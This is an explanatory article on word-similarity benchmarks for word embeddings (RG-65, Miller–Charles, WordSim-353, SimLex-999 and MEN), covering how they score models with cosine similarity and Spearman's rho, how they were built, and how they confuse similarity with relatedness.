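# Word-similarity benchmarks for embeddings: what RG-65, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 measure, and where they mislead

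## What is a word-similarity benchmark, and how does it score an embedding?

A word-similarity benchmark is a list of word pairs that people have rated for closeness of meaning. Researchers use it to test word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model has learned to represent words. People rate *money* and *cash* as very close and *stock* and *jaguar* as almost unrelated, so good embeddings should place *money* nearer to *cash* than *stock* to *jaguar*. The benchmark compares the model's ordering of all the pairs with people's ordering and gives a single score, which is 1 when the two orderings match exactly.

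The three best-known lists are named for the number of word pairs they contain. RG-65 dates from 1965, WordSim-353 from 2002 and SimLex-999 from 2015. In all three, the words appear without a surrounding sentence, and each pair's score is an average over a group of raters. The scores run from 0 to 4 in RG-65 and from 0 to 10 in the other two.

### How a word becomes a vector

An embedding, also called a word vector, represents a word as a point in space whose coordinates come from text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, start with counting. For each occurrence of *cherry* in a large body of text, they count the nearby words, for instance those within four places on either side. In their counts from Wikipedia, *cherry* has *pie* nearby 442 times and *computer* twice, while *information* has *pie* nearby 5 times and *computer* 3,325 times.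 A word's row of counts, with one count for every word in the vocabulary, is already a vector.

Count vectors are very long and consist mostly of zeros. The embeddings that researchers usually test are shorter, with 50 to 1,000 numbers each, and are learned through training. The best-known example is word2vec, a software package from 2013. Its skip-gram method trains a small classifier to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another. For example, the classifier learns that *jam* is more likely to appear near *apricot* than a randomly drawn word such as *aardvark* is. Each training step moves the vectors of words that occur together slightly closer and pushes those of the random pairs apart. The classifier's learned weights serve as the embeddings, and its predictions are no longer needed. Two later methods, GloVe and fastText, also learn from which words occur together, and fastText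 also uses fragments of each word's spelling.

Nothing in this training supplies a definition of any word. The reason to expect meaning in the result is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. The linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated it in the 1950s, having noticed that synonyms such as *oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in the same surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the word *ongchoi*. Someone who has never met the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it is superb over rice and that its leaves go with salty sauces, will guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* and *chard* occur in much the same phrases. (It is water spinach.)

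Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough built RG-65, the earliest benchmark, to test this hypothesis before there were embeddings. They found a positive correlation between how similar people judged words to be and how similar the words' contexts were, as *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) recounts. Researchers now take the hypothesis as roughly true and use the ratings to judge the vectors. A low score may therefore mean that the vectors are poor, or that the raters had in mind a kind of closeness that contexts do not reveal.

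Word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. *Mouse* has the same vector whether the text is about rodents or computers. A language model such as BERT produces contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding text, so *mouse* gets different vectors in a sentence about cheese and a sentence about keyboards. Lists of word pairs without context suit static embeddings, because each word has exactly one vector to look up. Testing a language model on such a list requires first deciding how to extract a vector for a word with no sentence around it.

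### From two vectors to one score

The procedure has four steps: look up the two vectors for each pair, compute how close they are, rank the pairs by closeness, and correlate that ranking with the human one. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where the length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The fraction equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

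Dividing by the lengths is important because frequent words tend to have longer vectors, so the dot product alone would make them look close to many other words. With the division, doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the cosine, which is what Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) mean in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* by calling the measure robust to scaling. Jurafsky and Martin apply the formula to their Wikipedia counts, using only the columns for *pie*, *data* and *computer*. *Information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*.

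Once every pair has a cosine, the evaluator sorts the pairs twice, by cosine and by human score, and compares the two orders with Spearman's ρ (rho), a correlation between rankings. *Weight Initialization in Neural Language Models* (2018) gives the common formula and applies it to WordSim-353:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs, d is the difference between a pair's positions in the two rankings, and Σ sums the squared differences over all pairs. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

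Five word pairs from WordSim-353 illustrate the arithmetic. Faruqui and colleagues print these pairs with their human scores, but the cosines in this table are invented.

| Pair | Human score | Human rank | Cosine (invented) | Model rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| money – cash | 9.15 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| love – sex | 6.77 | 2 | 0.45 | 3 | 1 |
| lad – brother | 4.46 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| development – issue | 3.97 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 1 |
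| stock – jaguar | 0.92 | 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The imaginary model's ranking is correct except at two places in the list, where two neighbouring word pairs are swapped.

Because the rank differences are squared, large displacements lower ρ much more than small ones, especially on a longer list. In a perfect ordering of all 353 pairs, swapping two neighbours lowers ρ by less than a millionth, while swapping the top and bottom pairs lowers it by about 0.034.

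### Why ranks, and what happens to ties

Spearman's ρ reaches 1 if the cosine goes up whenever the human score does. Pearson's r, an alternative, correlates the raw numbers and reaches 1 only if they lie on a straight line. The difference in units doesn't matter, since multiplying all the cosines by ten or adding a constant to them leaves Pearson's r unchanged. But a straight line would require a step from 2 to 4 on a rater's scale to correspond to the same change in cosine as a step from 7 to 9, and there is no particular reason why it should.

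For the five pairs in the table, the model's cosines give a Pearson's r of 0.84. Suppose another model gives the same pairs, in table order, cosines of 0.92, 0.90, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.89. Pearson's r falls to 0.71, but ρ stays at 0.8 because the ranking is the same.

The score is usually Spearman's ρ, though practice varies a little. The Association for Computational Linguistics' results page, *WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection (State of the art)*, orders its entries by ρ and also lists Pearson's r. The two can differ noticeably. For one knowledge-based method from 1998, the page lists a ρ of 0.302 and an r of 0.356. Readers who compare scores across papers have to check which coefficient each paper used.

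Word pairs can easily tie when their scores are averages of a dozen or so ratings on a fixed scale. Tied pairs share the mean of the positions they occupy, so if *development–issue* and *stock–jaguar* both had a cosine of 0.20 in the example, each would get rank 4.5. The short formula above holds only when there are no ties. The general definition of Spearman's ρ, which is Pearson's r computed on the ranks, also works with ties. In the altered example, the short formula gives 0.875 and the correct calculation gives 0.872. A single tie makes little difference, but some ways of handling missing words create dozens at once.

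### Missing words

A static model has vectors only for the words in its vocabulary, so it cannot compute a cosine for a pair if either word is missing. Its coverage is the share of pairs for which it has both vectors. Coverage is rarely a problem for English models on the classic lists. *On SkipGram Word Embedding Models with Negative Sampling* (2020) reports that a model with a vocabulary of 153,378 words from Wikipedia covers all 65 pairs in RG-65, all 353 in WordSim-353 and 998 of the 999 in SimLex-999. The same model covers only 1,179 of the 2,034 pairs in Rare Words, a benchmark of uncommon words.

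There is no single rule for handling pairs with missing words. *A Common Semantic Space for Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Meta-Embeddings* (2020) describes earlier work that either gave such pairs a preset similarity, such as 0.5, or dropped them. Gensim, an open-source Python library for word vectors, drops them by default but can score them as 0 instead. By default, it also restricts the test to the first 300,000 words of the vocabulary, so a word can count as missing even if the model has a vector for it. Gensim returns the percentage of pairs with unknown words along with the correlation.

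These choices can decide which model scores highest. Netisopakul, Wohlgenannt and Pulich (2019), in *Word Similarity Datasets for Thai*, translated WordSim-353 into Thai, had native speakers re-rate the pairs, and tested five ready-made sets of Thai embeddings. Written Thai does not mark word boundaries, so software must split the text into words before training, and many dataset words never appear as single units in the result. The Thai word for *theater*, for instance, is a compound of the words for *hall* and *drama*. The fastText model had two million vectors but lacked at least one word in 237 of the 353 pairs. The table gives Spearman's ρ for three of the five models under different treatments of missing words.

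| Treatment of missing words | fastText | Kyu-ft | thai2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each with the average of all vectors | 0.182 | 0.331 | 0.384 |
| Build each from its component words where possible | 0.347 | 0.572 | 0.471 |
| Drop the pairs concerned | 0.750 (116 pairs left) | 0.749 (136 left) | 0.554 (241 left) |

A different one of the five models ranks first under each treatment, although fastText's lead in the last row is only 0.001. The average vectors used in the top row penalise poor coverage heavily, and in an odd way, because when both words of a pair are missing, they get the same vector and their cosine is 1, as if they were perfect synonyms. Dropping pairs avoids this, but then fastText is scored on 116 pairs and thai2vec on 241. Netisopakul and colleagues doubt that the scores in the last row would stay as high with full coverage, since the remaining pairs tend to consist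 of common words, for which models learn better vectors.

A fairer comparison uses only the items that every model covers. *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (2016) uses a related test, in which a model has to find the odd word out in a group, and reports results both for each model's own vocabulary and for the words that all the models share. The same practice would suit word pairs, because without it a score is hard to interpret when a model doesn't cover the whole list.

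### What the score leaves out

Because ρ depends only on order, it carries no information about absolute distances. The first set of invented cosines above runs from 0.20 to 0.70 and the second from 0.88 to 0.92, yet both have the same ρ of 0.8. A program that treats any two words with a cosine above 0.6 as synonyms would accept only *money–cash* under the first model, but all five pairs, including *stock–jaguar*, under the second.

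Ranking also discards the spacing of the human scores. Raters put 2.38 points between *money–cash* and *love–sex* and only 0.49 between *lad–brother* and *development–issue*, but each gap is one place in the ranking. A model therefore loses the same amount for reversing a near-tie as for reversing two neighbours whose ratings are far apart.

A benchmark score also covers only the words on the benchmark's list. WordSim-353 can contain at most 706 different words, under half a percent of the 153,378-word Wikipedia vocabulary mentioned above. That vocabulary allows about 11.8 billion pairs, of which the benchmark checks 353. Whether the score holds for the other pairs depends on how well the list represents the language, which the formula does not measure.

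### Intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation

Word similarity is an intrinsic evaluation, a test of the vectors themselves. An extrinsic evaluation uses the vectors in another task and measures how well the resulting system performs. Typical tasks are labelling parts of speech, finding the names of people and organisations in a text, and deciding whether a review is favourable. Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, counts 16 intrinsic methods and 12 extrinsic ones, and ranks word similarity among the most popular and most frequently criticised.

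Jurafsky and Martin regard extrinsic evaluation as the more important of the two, which is hard to dispute when the purpose of the vectors is known in advance. But it is slow, because someone has to obtain labelled data, train a second model that takes the embeddings as input, and repeat the training for every set of embeddings compared. The result may also apply only to that task. Bakarov points to evidence that embeddings which do well on one task do not reliably do well on another. For example, a part-of-speech tagger benefits from vectors that put all nouns close together, whatever they mean, but this grouping is of little use for recognising paraphrases.

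A word-similarity test needs none of this, because the ratings already exist and there is no second model to train. For vectors of 300 numbers, the cosines for WordSim-353 take roughly 320,000 multiplications, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Faruqui and colleagues name speed and low computational demands as the main attractions, because a researcher can change a setting, retrain the embeddings and immediately see whether the score has changed. They add that the field had no standard extrinsic test, so researchers used word similarity instead.

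Word-similarity lists lack the usual machine-learning split into separate parts for training a model, adjusting its settings and testing it. A researcher who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best WordSim-353 score has tuned the vectors to the test, as Faruqui and colleagues point out, so that score will overstate how good the vectors are. One remedy they describe is to tune on one list and report results on the others.

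## How were RG-65, WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 made?

Tuning a model on one list and reporting its score on another makes sense only if both lists test roughly the same thing. The three main lists were made for different purposes. RG-65 came from an experiment on the distributional hypothesis, and WordSim-353 came from research on web search. Only SimLex-999 was made to test models of word meaning. These purposes affected which words were included, what instructions the raters read, and how much the ratings were cleaned afterwards.

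### RG-65: 65 slips of paper

Rubenstein and Goodenough used the ratings to test the distributional hypothesis. They compared them with a measure of how many words the contexts of the two nouns in each pair had in common.

All 65 pairs consist of ordinary English nouns. According to *Roget's Thesaurus and Semantic Similarity* (2012), Rubenstein and Goodenough saw no need for technical vocabulary because they were studying a general property of language. The pairs range from near-synonyms to nouns with nothing in common, such as *cord* and *smile*. *Roget's Thesaurus as a Lexical Resource for Natural Language Processing* (2012) lists *gem–jewel* and *midday–noon* highest, at 3.94 out of 4, followed by *automobile–car* at 3.92, with *magician–wizard* lower at 3.21. Mohammad and Hirst (2006), in *Distributional Measures of Semantic Distance*, point out that the list has no pairs of words that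 are related but not similar, such as *surgeon* and *scalpel*.

Each RG-65 rater was given 65 slips of paper with one word pair on each. According to *A New Set of Norms for Semantic Relatedness Measures* (Szumlanski, Gomez and Sims, 2013), the rater read all the slips, sorted them by "similarity of meaning", and then scored each pair from 0.0 (completely dissimilar) to 4.0 (strongly synonymous). Because raters had seen and ordered all the pairs before scoring them, they could score each pair relative to the others. This procedure is practical for 65 pairs but hardly for the 999 in SimLex-999.

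Rubenstein and Goodenough paid 51 undergraduates to rate the word pairs in RG-65, in one group of 15 and another of 36, according to the fullest published account, *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017). The two groups' average ratings correlated at r = 0.99, and Rubenstein and Goodenough merged them, so each score is a mean over 51 people. Only these means are available, so nobody can now check how widely opinions differed on a given pair. The group of 15 also rated 36 of the pairs again two weeks later, to show how consistently people repeat their own judgements. Mohammad and Hirst also count 51 raters, but Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2015), in *SimLex-999*, give 15, which is the number of people in the repeat test.

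The positive correlation between shared contexts and similarity held under several definitions of context. But Rubenstein and Goodenough concluded from the shapes of the curves that shared context reliably indicates similarity only for pairs that are very similar in meaning. It could single out *gem–jewel*, but it was a poor guide to whether a pair rated 1 should rank below a pair rated 2. Later use of the list tends to obscure this limit.

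Spearman's ρ, by contrast, depends on how well a model orders the whole list, including the many pairs that are nowhere near synonymous. Modern embeddings may well order those pairs better than the 1965 measure did, since they learn from far more text and compare contexts in subtler ways than by the proportion of words they share. But the 1965 study, the first to compare the ratings with contexts, did not find contexts dependable over the full range of similarity that the benchmark now tests.

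### The Miller–Charles subset

In 1991 the psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles studied the same question using 30 of the 65 pairs. They chose ten pairs with original scores from 3 to 4, ten from 1 to 3, and ten from 0 to 1. A new group of 38 people rated the pairs using the 1965 instructions.

To compare the contexts of two nouns, Miller and Charles used human judgement instead of word counts. People sorted sentence contexts, and the measure was how well they could tell one noun's contexts from the other's. *Contextual correlates of semantic similarity* (Miller and Charles, 1991) reports that, in two separate collections of sentences, this ability fell linearly as the nouns became more similar. The linear relationship holds for moderately similar pairs as well as for synonyms, so it supports the distributional hypothesis more strongly than the 1965 result does. However, a person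 reading a sentence draws on grammar and general knowledge, which a count of shared words leaves out.

The new ratings correlated with the old ones at r = 0.97, but some neighbouring pairs changed places. Szumlanski and colleagues list the 1991 scores, in which *magician–wizard* (3.50) ranks above *midday–noon* (3.42), the reverse of their order in 1965. A typing error also changed *cord–smile* to *chord–smile*, which made no practical difference because both words are about equally unrelated to *smile*.

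Researchers have used the 30 Miller–Charles pairs as a separate benchmark. Results on Miller–Charles and RG-65 are not independent, because the 30 pairs make up nearly half of RG-65.

### WordSim-353: two sets of ratings in one file

Lev Finkelstein, Evgeniy Gabrilovich and five colleagues collected the WordSim-353 ratings for *Placing Search in Context* (2002), a study that used the text around a query to guide web search results. Related words are useful for this purpose even when they don't mean the same thing.

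WordSim-353 consists of two sets of word pairs. According to *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002), 13 people rated the first set of 153 pairs and 16 people rated the second set of 200, all with a near-native command of English. The files identify raters only by number, and the same number may refer to different people in the two sets, so the total could be anywhere from 16 to 29 people.

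The WordSim-353 instructions, which Hill and colleagues quote, asked raters for a "similarity score" but defined 0 as "totally unrelated" and 10 as "VERY closely related". They also told raters to treat antonyms as similar because opposites belong to the same domain. The wording mixes similarity with relatedness, which Hill and colleagues later set out to separate in SimLex-999.

The first set includes all 30 Miller–Charles pairs, with new scores from the 13 raters. *Lad–brother*, for example, scored 1.66 out of 4 in 1991, equivalent to 4.15 out of 10, and 4.46 in WordSim-353. The old and new scores for the 30 pairs correlate at r = 0.95. Mario Jarmasz and Stan Szpakowicz complained in 2003 that people find a scale of 0 to 10 harder to manage than one of 0 to 4. Any such difficulty had little effect on the average scores of these pairs. But the 30 pairs are a mild test, because they came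 from a list without related-but-dissimilar words, where the unclear instructions would matter most.

Jarmasz and Szpakowicz also objected to proper names. Szumlanski and colleagues repeat the example of *Arafat–terror*, a pair whose rating depends on the rater's politics and the news of the early 2000s. A model trained on text from another decade could place the two words differently even if it had learned both well.

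Finkelstein and colleagues averaged the raw scores for each pair and put one set after the other in the combined file. They did not correct for differences in generosity between the two groups of raters, so if the second group was more generous than the first, its pairs all sit slightly too high in the joint ranking. But the files for the two sets include every individual score, which allowed later researchers to measure how far the raters agreed.

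#### Repeated and identical words

WordSim-353 contains fewer than 353 different pairs. RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R, describes a version with 351 rows. It omits a second entry for *money–cash* and the pair *tiger–tiger*, which may have been in the original as a check on the raters.

*Tiger–tiger* has a score of 10.00, the maximum. Any static embedding gets this pair right automatically, because the cosine of a vector with itself is 1. This raises the benchmark score only slightly. In the formula for ρ, adding a pair that both rankings put first leaves Σd² unchanged and increases n by one, which multiplies the gap between ρ and 1 by (n − 1)/(n + 2). If a model scores 0.700 on the other 352 pairs, the factor is 351/354, and the score with *tiger–tiger* included is about 0.703. The repeated *money–cash* gives that pair twice the weight of any other. Such small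 differences matter mainly when two papers report slightly different scores for the same vectors, since one may have used the cleaned file.

Some words also recur in many pairs. An extract in Saarland University's *Exercise sheet 7* (2014) shows *tiger* paired with *jaguar* (8.00), *cat* (7.35), *carnivore* (7.08), *animal* (7.00), *mammal* (6.85), *fauna* (5.62) and *organism* (4.77). A model with a poor vector for *tiger* can do badly on all seven, so the 353 pairs are not independent tests of a model.

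In the same extract, *jaguar–cat* scores 7.42 and *jaguar–car* scores 7.27. Raters evidently chose the sense of *jaguar* that fitted the second word, either the animal or the make of car. A static embedding has to place its one vector for *jaguar* near both *cat* and *car*.

### SimLex-999: choosing the pairs

Hill and colleagues objected that WordSim-353 rates *coffee* and *cup* as closer than *car* and *train*. Coffee and a cup go together, but one is a drink and the other a container, while cars and trains both have wheels and engines and share a purpose. Hill and colleagues wanted SimLex-999 to be a list on which a model could do well only by distinguishing similarity from this kind of connection, which they call association.

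SimLex-999 needed many pairs of words that are associated but not similar. Hill and colleagues found them in the University of South Florida free-association norms, a collection of about 72,000 word pairs. To produce the norms, psychologists gave people one of 5,000 cue words and asked for the first related word that came to mind. The pairs include synonyms, opposites such as *good–evil*, members of the same category such as *cat–dog*, and words that only occur together, such as *refrigerator–food*.

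Hill and colleagues removed pairs from the pool if they contained a multi-word expression (*hot dog–mustard*) or a capital letter (*Mexico–sun*). They then kept only words that belong to one part of speech at least 75% of the time in the British National Corpus, a large collection of text with every word labelled by part of speech. They also excluded pairs that mixed parts of speech, such as *white–rabbit*, because they doubted that people could sensibly judge how similar an adjective is to a noun. They drew 900 of the remaining pairs: 600 of nouns, 200 of verbs and 100 of adjectives.

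The other 99 pairs are unassociated. Hill and colleagues made them by randomly recombining words from the other 900 pairs, so *cat–dog* and *body–abdomen* could yield *dog–abdomen*. They discarded any new pair that appeared in the norms. They also required that both words had served as cues, since otherwise a pair might be absent only because nobody had tested it. This added 66 noun pairs, 22 verb pairs and 11 adjective pairs, for totals of 666, 222 and 111.

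About nine in ten SimLex-999 pairs are thus associated to some degree. Nearly all pairs of words picked at random from a dictionary would be unconnected, and a model could order many of them using only information about which words appear together. That information is of limited use on SimLex-999 by design, so the score describes a model's performance on a selected and difficult kind of pair.

#### Balancing concrete and abstract words

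A word is concrete to the extent that people can directly perceive what it stands for. Earlier lists consist largely of concrete words, unlike everyday vocabulary. According to the Florida ratings, 72% of the different nouns and verbs in the British National Corpus are more abstract than *war*.

The norms include concreteness ratings from 1 to 7, which Hill and colleagues used to divide the candidate pairs into four classes. They split the pairs by whether the first word was concrete (rated above 4) or abstract, and then by whether the gap between the two words' ratings was above or below the median.

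| First word | Second word |
|---|---|
| Concrete | About as concrete |
| Concrete | Clearly more abstract |
| Abstract | About as abstract |
| Abstract | Clearly more concrete |

Each concreteness class in SimLex-999 has an equal share of the noun pairs, of the verb pairs and of the adjective pairs. Nouns are on average more concrete than verbs, and verbs more concrete than adjectives, so an unplanned sample would have mixed up the effects of concreteness and part of speech. The equal shares let researchers compare a model's scores on concrete and abstract words without mainly comparing nouns with verbs.

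### SimLex-999: collecting the ratings

Hill and colleagues recruited 500 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants needed an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work and had to confirm they were native English speakers.

The SimLex-999 instructions, which *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* reproduces, explain similarity through examples instead of a definition. They start with synonyms (*cup–mug*, *glasses–spectacles*, *envy–jealousy*) and near-synonyms such as *alligator–crocodile* and *frog–toad*, then give three pairs that are related but not very similar: *car–tyre*, *car–motorway* and *car–crash*. Participants who were unsure were to ask themselves how close the two words were to being synonyms, and otherwise to trust their intuition. Hill and colleagues avoided a formal definition because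 it would have needed separate clauses for different kinds of words, making the task harder.

Before rating any pairs, participants answered two checkpoint questions, one with concrete words and one with abstract words. Each question showed three associated pairs and asked which pair was most similar. Among *bread–butter*, *bread–toast* and *stale–bread*, the right answer is *bread–toast*, because toast is a kind of bread. Further checkpoints came before the first adjectives and the first verbs, in case participants had forgotten what counted as similar.

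Hill and colleagues considered showing the words in sentences but decided against it, because choosing the senses of each word and the sentences to represent them would have been subjective, and they would have needed many times more ratings. They also argued that the second word in a pair usually makes clear which sense of the first is meant, as with *jaguar*.

Participants rated pairs in whole numbers from 0 to 6 by moving a slider, with six or seven pairs on a page. The slider started at 0, but even to give a 0 participants had to move it and bring it back, so nobody could click through the survey without touching it. Each page after the first began with the last pair from the page before, which participants had to give the same rating again, as a reference point for the new pairs. This was a modest substitute for the sorting in RG-65, where raters could compare every pair with every other.

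#### One set of pairs for everybody

Hill and colleagues divided the 999 pairs in SimLex-999 into ten parts and had a different group of about 50 people rate each part. As with the two groups in WordSim-353, one group might happen to be stricter than another, so they had all 500 participants rate a consistency set of 20 pairs (14 of nouns, 4 of verbs and 2 of adjectives).

Hill and colleagues report that each participant rated 119 pairs: the 20 shared pairs and 99 that appeared only in that participant's part. These figures don't quite add up, because removing 20 pairs from 999 leaves 979, or just under 98 for each of the ten parts, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the method. Participants took between 8 and 21 minutes, or roughly 4 to 11 seconds per pair, including checkpoints.

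#### Correcting and removing raters

Because everyone had rated the consistency set, Hill and colleagues could compare each person's average on it with the group's. For 32 people, the difference was more than one point but never more than two. To make the comparison between the ten parts fairer, Hill and colleagues shifted every rating these people gave by one point, which brought their averages closer to the group's. For example, if a participant averaged 4.4 on the shared pairs and the group averaged 3.0, every 5 from that participant became a 4 and every 3 became a 2. Ratings of 0 stayed at 0, so the correction lost a little detail by merging that person's 0s and 1s.

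Next, Hill and colleagues removed 99 participants, about a fifth of the total, who failed at least one of three conditions:

- Their ratings had to correlate reasonably well with other people's. Anyone whose average correlation was more than one standard deviation below the mean was out.
- They could not be among the 50 people whose removal would raise overall agreement the most.
- They had to answer every checkpoint question correctly. Only six people failed to.

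So hardly any raters were removed for demonstrably misunderstanding the task. The first two conditions remove people who disagree with the majority, whether they clicked carelessly or held a considered minority view. This also raises agreement among the remaining raters, which matters when comparing the dataset's agreement figure with those of lists that kept every rater.

After the removals, every pair still had ratings from at least 36 people. Hill and colleagues averaged each pair's ratings and multiplied by 10/6 to convert the 0–6 scale to 0–10, so one step on the slider is worth 1.67 points in the published scores. The rescaling makes the scores look comparable with those in WordSim-353, but it doesn't affect a model's ρ.

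### MEN: choosing between pairs

MEN, which Elia Bruni and colleagues introduced in 2012, is larger than the other lists, with 3,000 pairs. Its words come from a bank of labelled images, so they lean heavily towards visible things. Native English speakers judged the pairs through Mechanical Turk.

These raters saw two word pairs at a time and chose the one whose words were more related, rather than rating each pair on a numerical scale. Each pair went through 50 such comparisons, and its score is the number it won. *Sun–sunlight* won all 50, *river–water* 49 and *green–grey* 36.

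*Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* suggests that choosing between two pairs probably comes more naturally to people than rating one with a number. The method also removes the need for a correction like the one in SimLex-999, because raters who only choose between pairs cannot be too generous. But a pair's score depends partly on which pairs it was compared with, so a middling pair could score well if the others were weakly related. MEN also has only 51 possible scores for 3,000 pairs, an average of about 59 pairs per score, so ties are common and the short formula for ρ cannot be used.

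### The five datasets side by side

| | RG-65 | Miller–Charles | WordSim-353 | SimLex-999 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1965 | 1991 | 2002 | 2015 | 2012 |
| Original purpose | Test whether similar words share contexts | Same question, with people sorting contexts | Research on web search | Test whether models separate similarity from association | Test how well models capture relatedness |
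| Pairs | 65 | 30, all from RG-65 | 353, including one repeat and *tiger–tiger* | 999 | 3,000 |
| Words | Everyday nouns | Everyday nouns | Mostly nouns, some proper names | 666 noun, 222 verb and 111 adjective pairs, balanced for concreteness | Mostly concrete words, from an image bank |
| Raters | 51 students | 38 people | 13 for one set, 16 for the other | 500 online, 401 kept; at least 36 per pair | Online workers; 50 comparisons per pair |
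| Scale | 0–4, after sorting | 0–4 | 0–10 | 0–6, stretched to 0–10 | 0–50 comparisons won |
| What raters judged, by the instructions | "Similarity of meaning" | "Similarity of meaning" | "Similarity", on a scale from unrelated to closely related | Closeness to being synonyms | Which of two pairs is more related |
| Processing | Two groups merged, then averaged | Averaged | Averaged, then two sets joined | 32 raters adjusted, 99 removed, then averaged | Wins counted |

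## Do the ratings measure similarity, relatedness or something else?

WordSim-353's instructions mixed similarity with relatedness. So does the dataset's web page, where Gabrilovich presents the scores as similarity judgements and then says the raters had to estimate relatedness.

Raters give many pairs about the same score whether they judge similarity or relatedness. *Coast–shore* scores 9.10 in WordSim-353 and 9.00 in SimLex-999, where raters were told to judge similarity alone. But *clothes–closet* scores 8.00 in WordSim-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999, because clothes belong in a closet but aren't similar to one. *Coffee–cup* outranks *car–train* in WordSim-353 for the same reason, and *Maradona–football* scores 8.62, although Hill and colleagues point out that the two are hardly synonyms. Placing clothes far from closets therefore lowers a model's score on WordSim-353 and raises it on SimLex-999.

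### How far similarity and relatedness overlap

Two things can be both similar and related, as cars and bikes are. Pairs that are similar but only weakly related are harder to find than pairs that are related but not similar, such as *car* and *petrol*. As examples of the harder kind, Hill and colleagues suggest common words paired with rare synonyms, such as *camel* and *dromedary*.

Similarity and relatedness overlap in the 72,000 word pairs of the Florida free-association norms. Relatedness here is the share of people who answered the first word with the second, and similarity is based on the distance between the two words in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of categories. The two measures correlated at ρ = 0.65, so strongly associated words also tend to be similar. But more than a tenth of the pairs, including *refrigerator–food* and *sheriff–police*, scored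 below 0.25 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. A model that captures only relatedness can therefore order most pairs on a similarity list fairly well but go wrong on a minority.

Szumlanski and colleagues took the 30 Miller–Charles pairs, which people had rated for similarity in 1991, and asked new raters how closely related in meaning the words were. The scale again ran from 0 to 4.

| Pair | Similarity (1991) | Relatedness (2013) |
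|---|---|---|
| gem – jewel | 3.84 | 3.98 |
| journey – car | 1.16 | 3.00 |
| food – rooster | 0.89 | 2.59 |
| forest – graveyard | 0.84 | 2.01 |
| noon – string | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Synonyms stayed near the top and unconnected words near the bottom, while pairs like *journey–car* rose by up to two points. The average rose only from 3.28 to 3.55 among the 15 pairs with the highest similarity scores, but from 0.66 to 1.72 among the other 15.

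Even so, the two sets of scores correlate at r = 0.91. Half the pairs are similar and therefore also related, and these pairs largely determine the correlation. A high correlation between two sets of ratings is thus weak evidence that the raters judged the same thing, particularly if few pairs are related without being similar.

The 0.95 correlation between the WordSim-353 and 1991 scores is closer to the 0.96 from another repeat of the similarity study. On these pairs, the WordSim-353 raters seem to have judged similarity more than relatedness. With only 30 pairs, the difference could be due to chance, but it is a first sign that the WordSim-353 ratings mix similarity and relatedness.

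### Splitting WordSim-353 in two

The best-known attempt to fix WordSim-353 is *A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches* (Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues, 2009), which divided the word pairs into a similarity subset and a relatedness subset without changing their scores.

Three annotators first labelled the relation between the words in each pair. The language-resource archive PORTULAN CLARIN lists the labels: identical words, synonyms, antonyms, a category and its member, two members of one category, a part and its whole, or none of these. Pairs with none of these relations could still be connected by topic, so they were divided by their original ratings. According to RDocumentation, those scoring below 5.0 count as unrelated. Both subsets include all 103 unrelated pairs, so that each covers the low end of the scale.

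According to Chiu, Korhonen and Pyysalo's *Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance* (2016), the similarity subset has 203 pairs and the relatedness subset has 252. Removing the pairs that appear in both leaves 100 similar pairs and 149 related ones.

Agirre and colleagues compared several methods on the two subsets. Two of the methods learned from four billion web documents. The bag-of-words method counts which words occur near a given word, in any order. The context-window method records the whole sequence of surrounding words, with a gap in place of the word itself. It gives *grin* and *smile* similar vectors because both fit the gap in a phrase such as "had a giant … on his face". The other methods start a random walk from each word along WordNet's links and compare where the two walks tend to go. One version also follows links to the words in each entry's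 definition.

| Method | All of WordSim-353 (ρ) | Similarity subset | Relatedness subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context windows | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Bag of words | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| WordNet, without definitions | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| WordNet, with definitions | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Bag of words beats context windows on the full list, but the order is reversed on the similarity subset. This makes sense because words that can fill the same gap in a sentence are usually the same kind of thing, while *movie* and *star* just turn up in the same passages. WordNet's definitions have a similar effect to the bag of words. They hardly change the score on similar pairs but raise the score on related pairs from 0.38 to 0.56, presumably because a word's definition contains related words. The margins of error are wide enough to make the exact order of the methods uncertain, but the difference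 of 0.31 between the context-window method's scores on similar and related pairs is hard to dismiss, and a single score for all of WordSim-353 hides it.

#### Why the split does not repair the list

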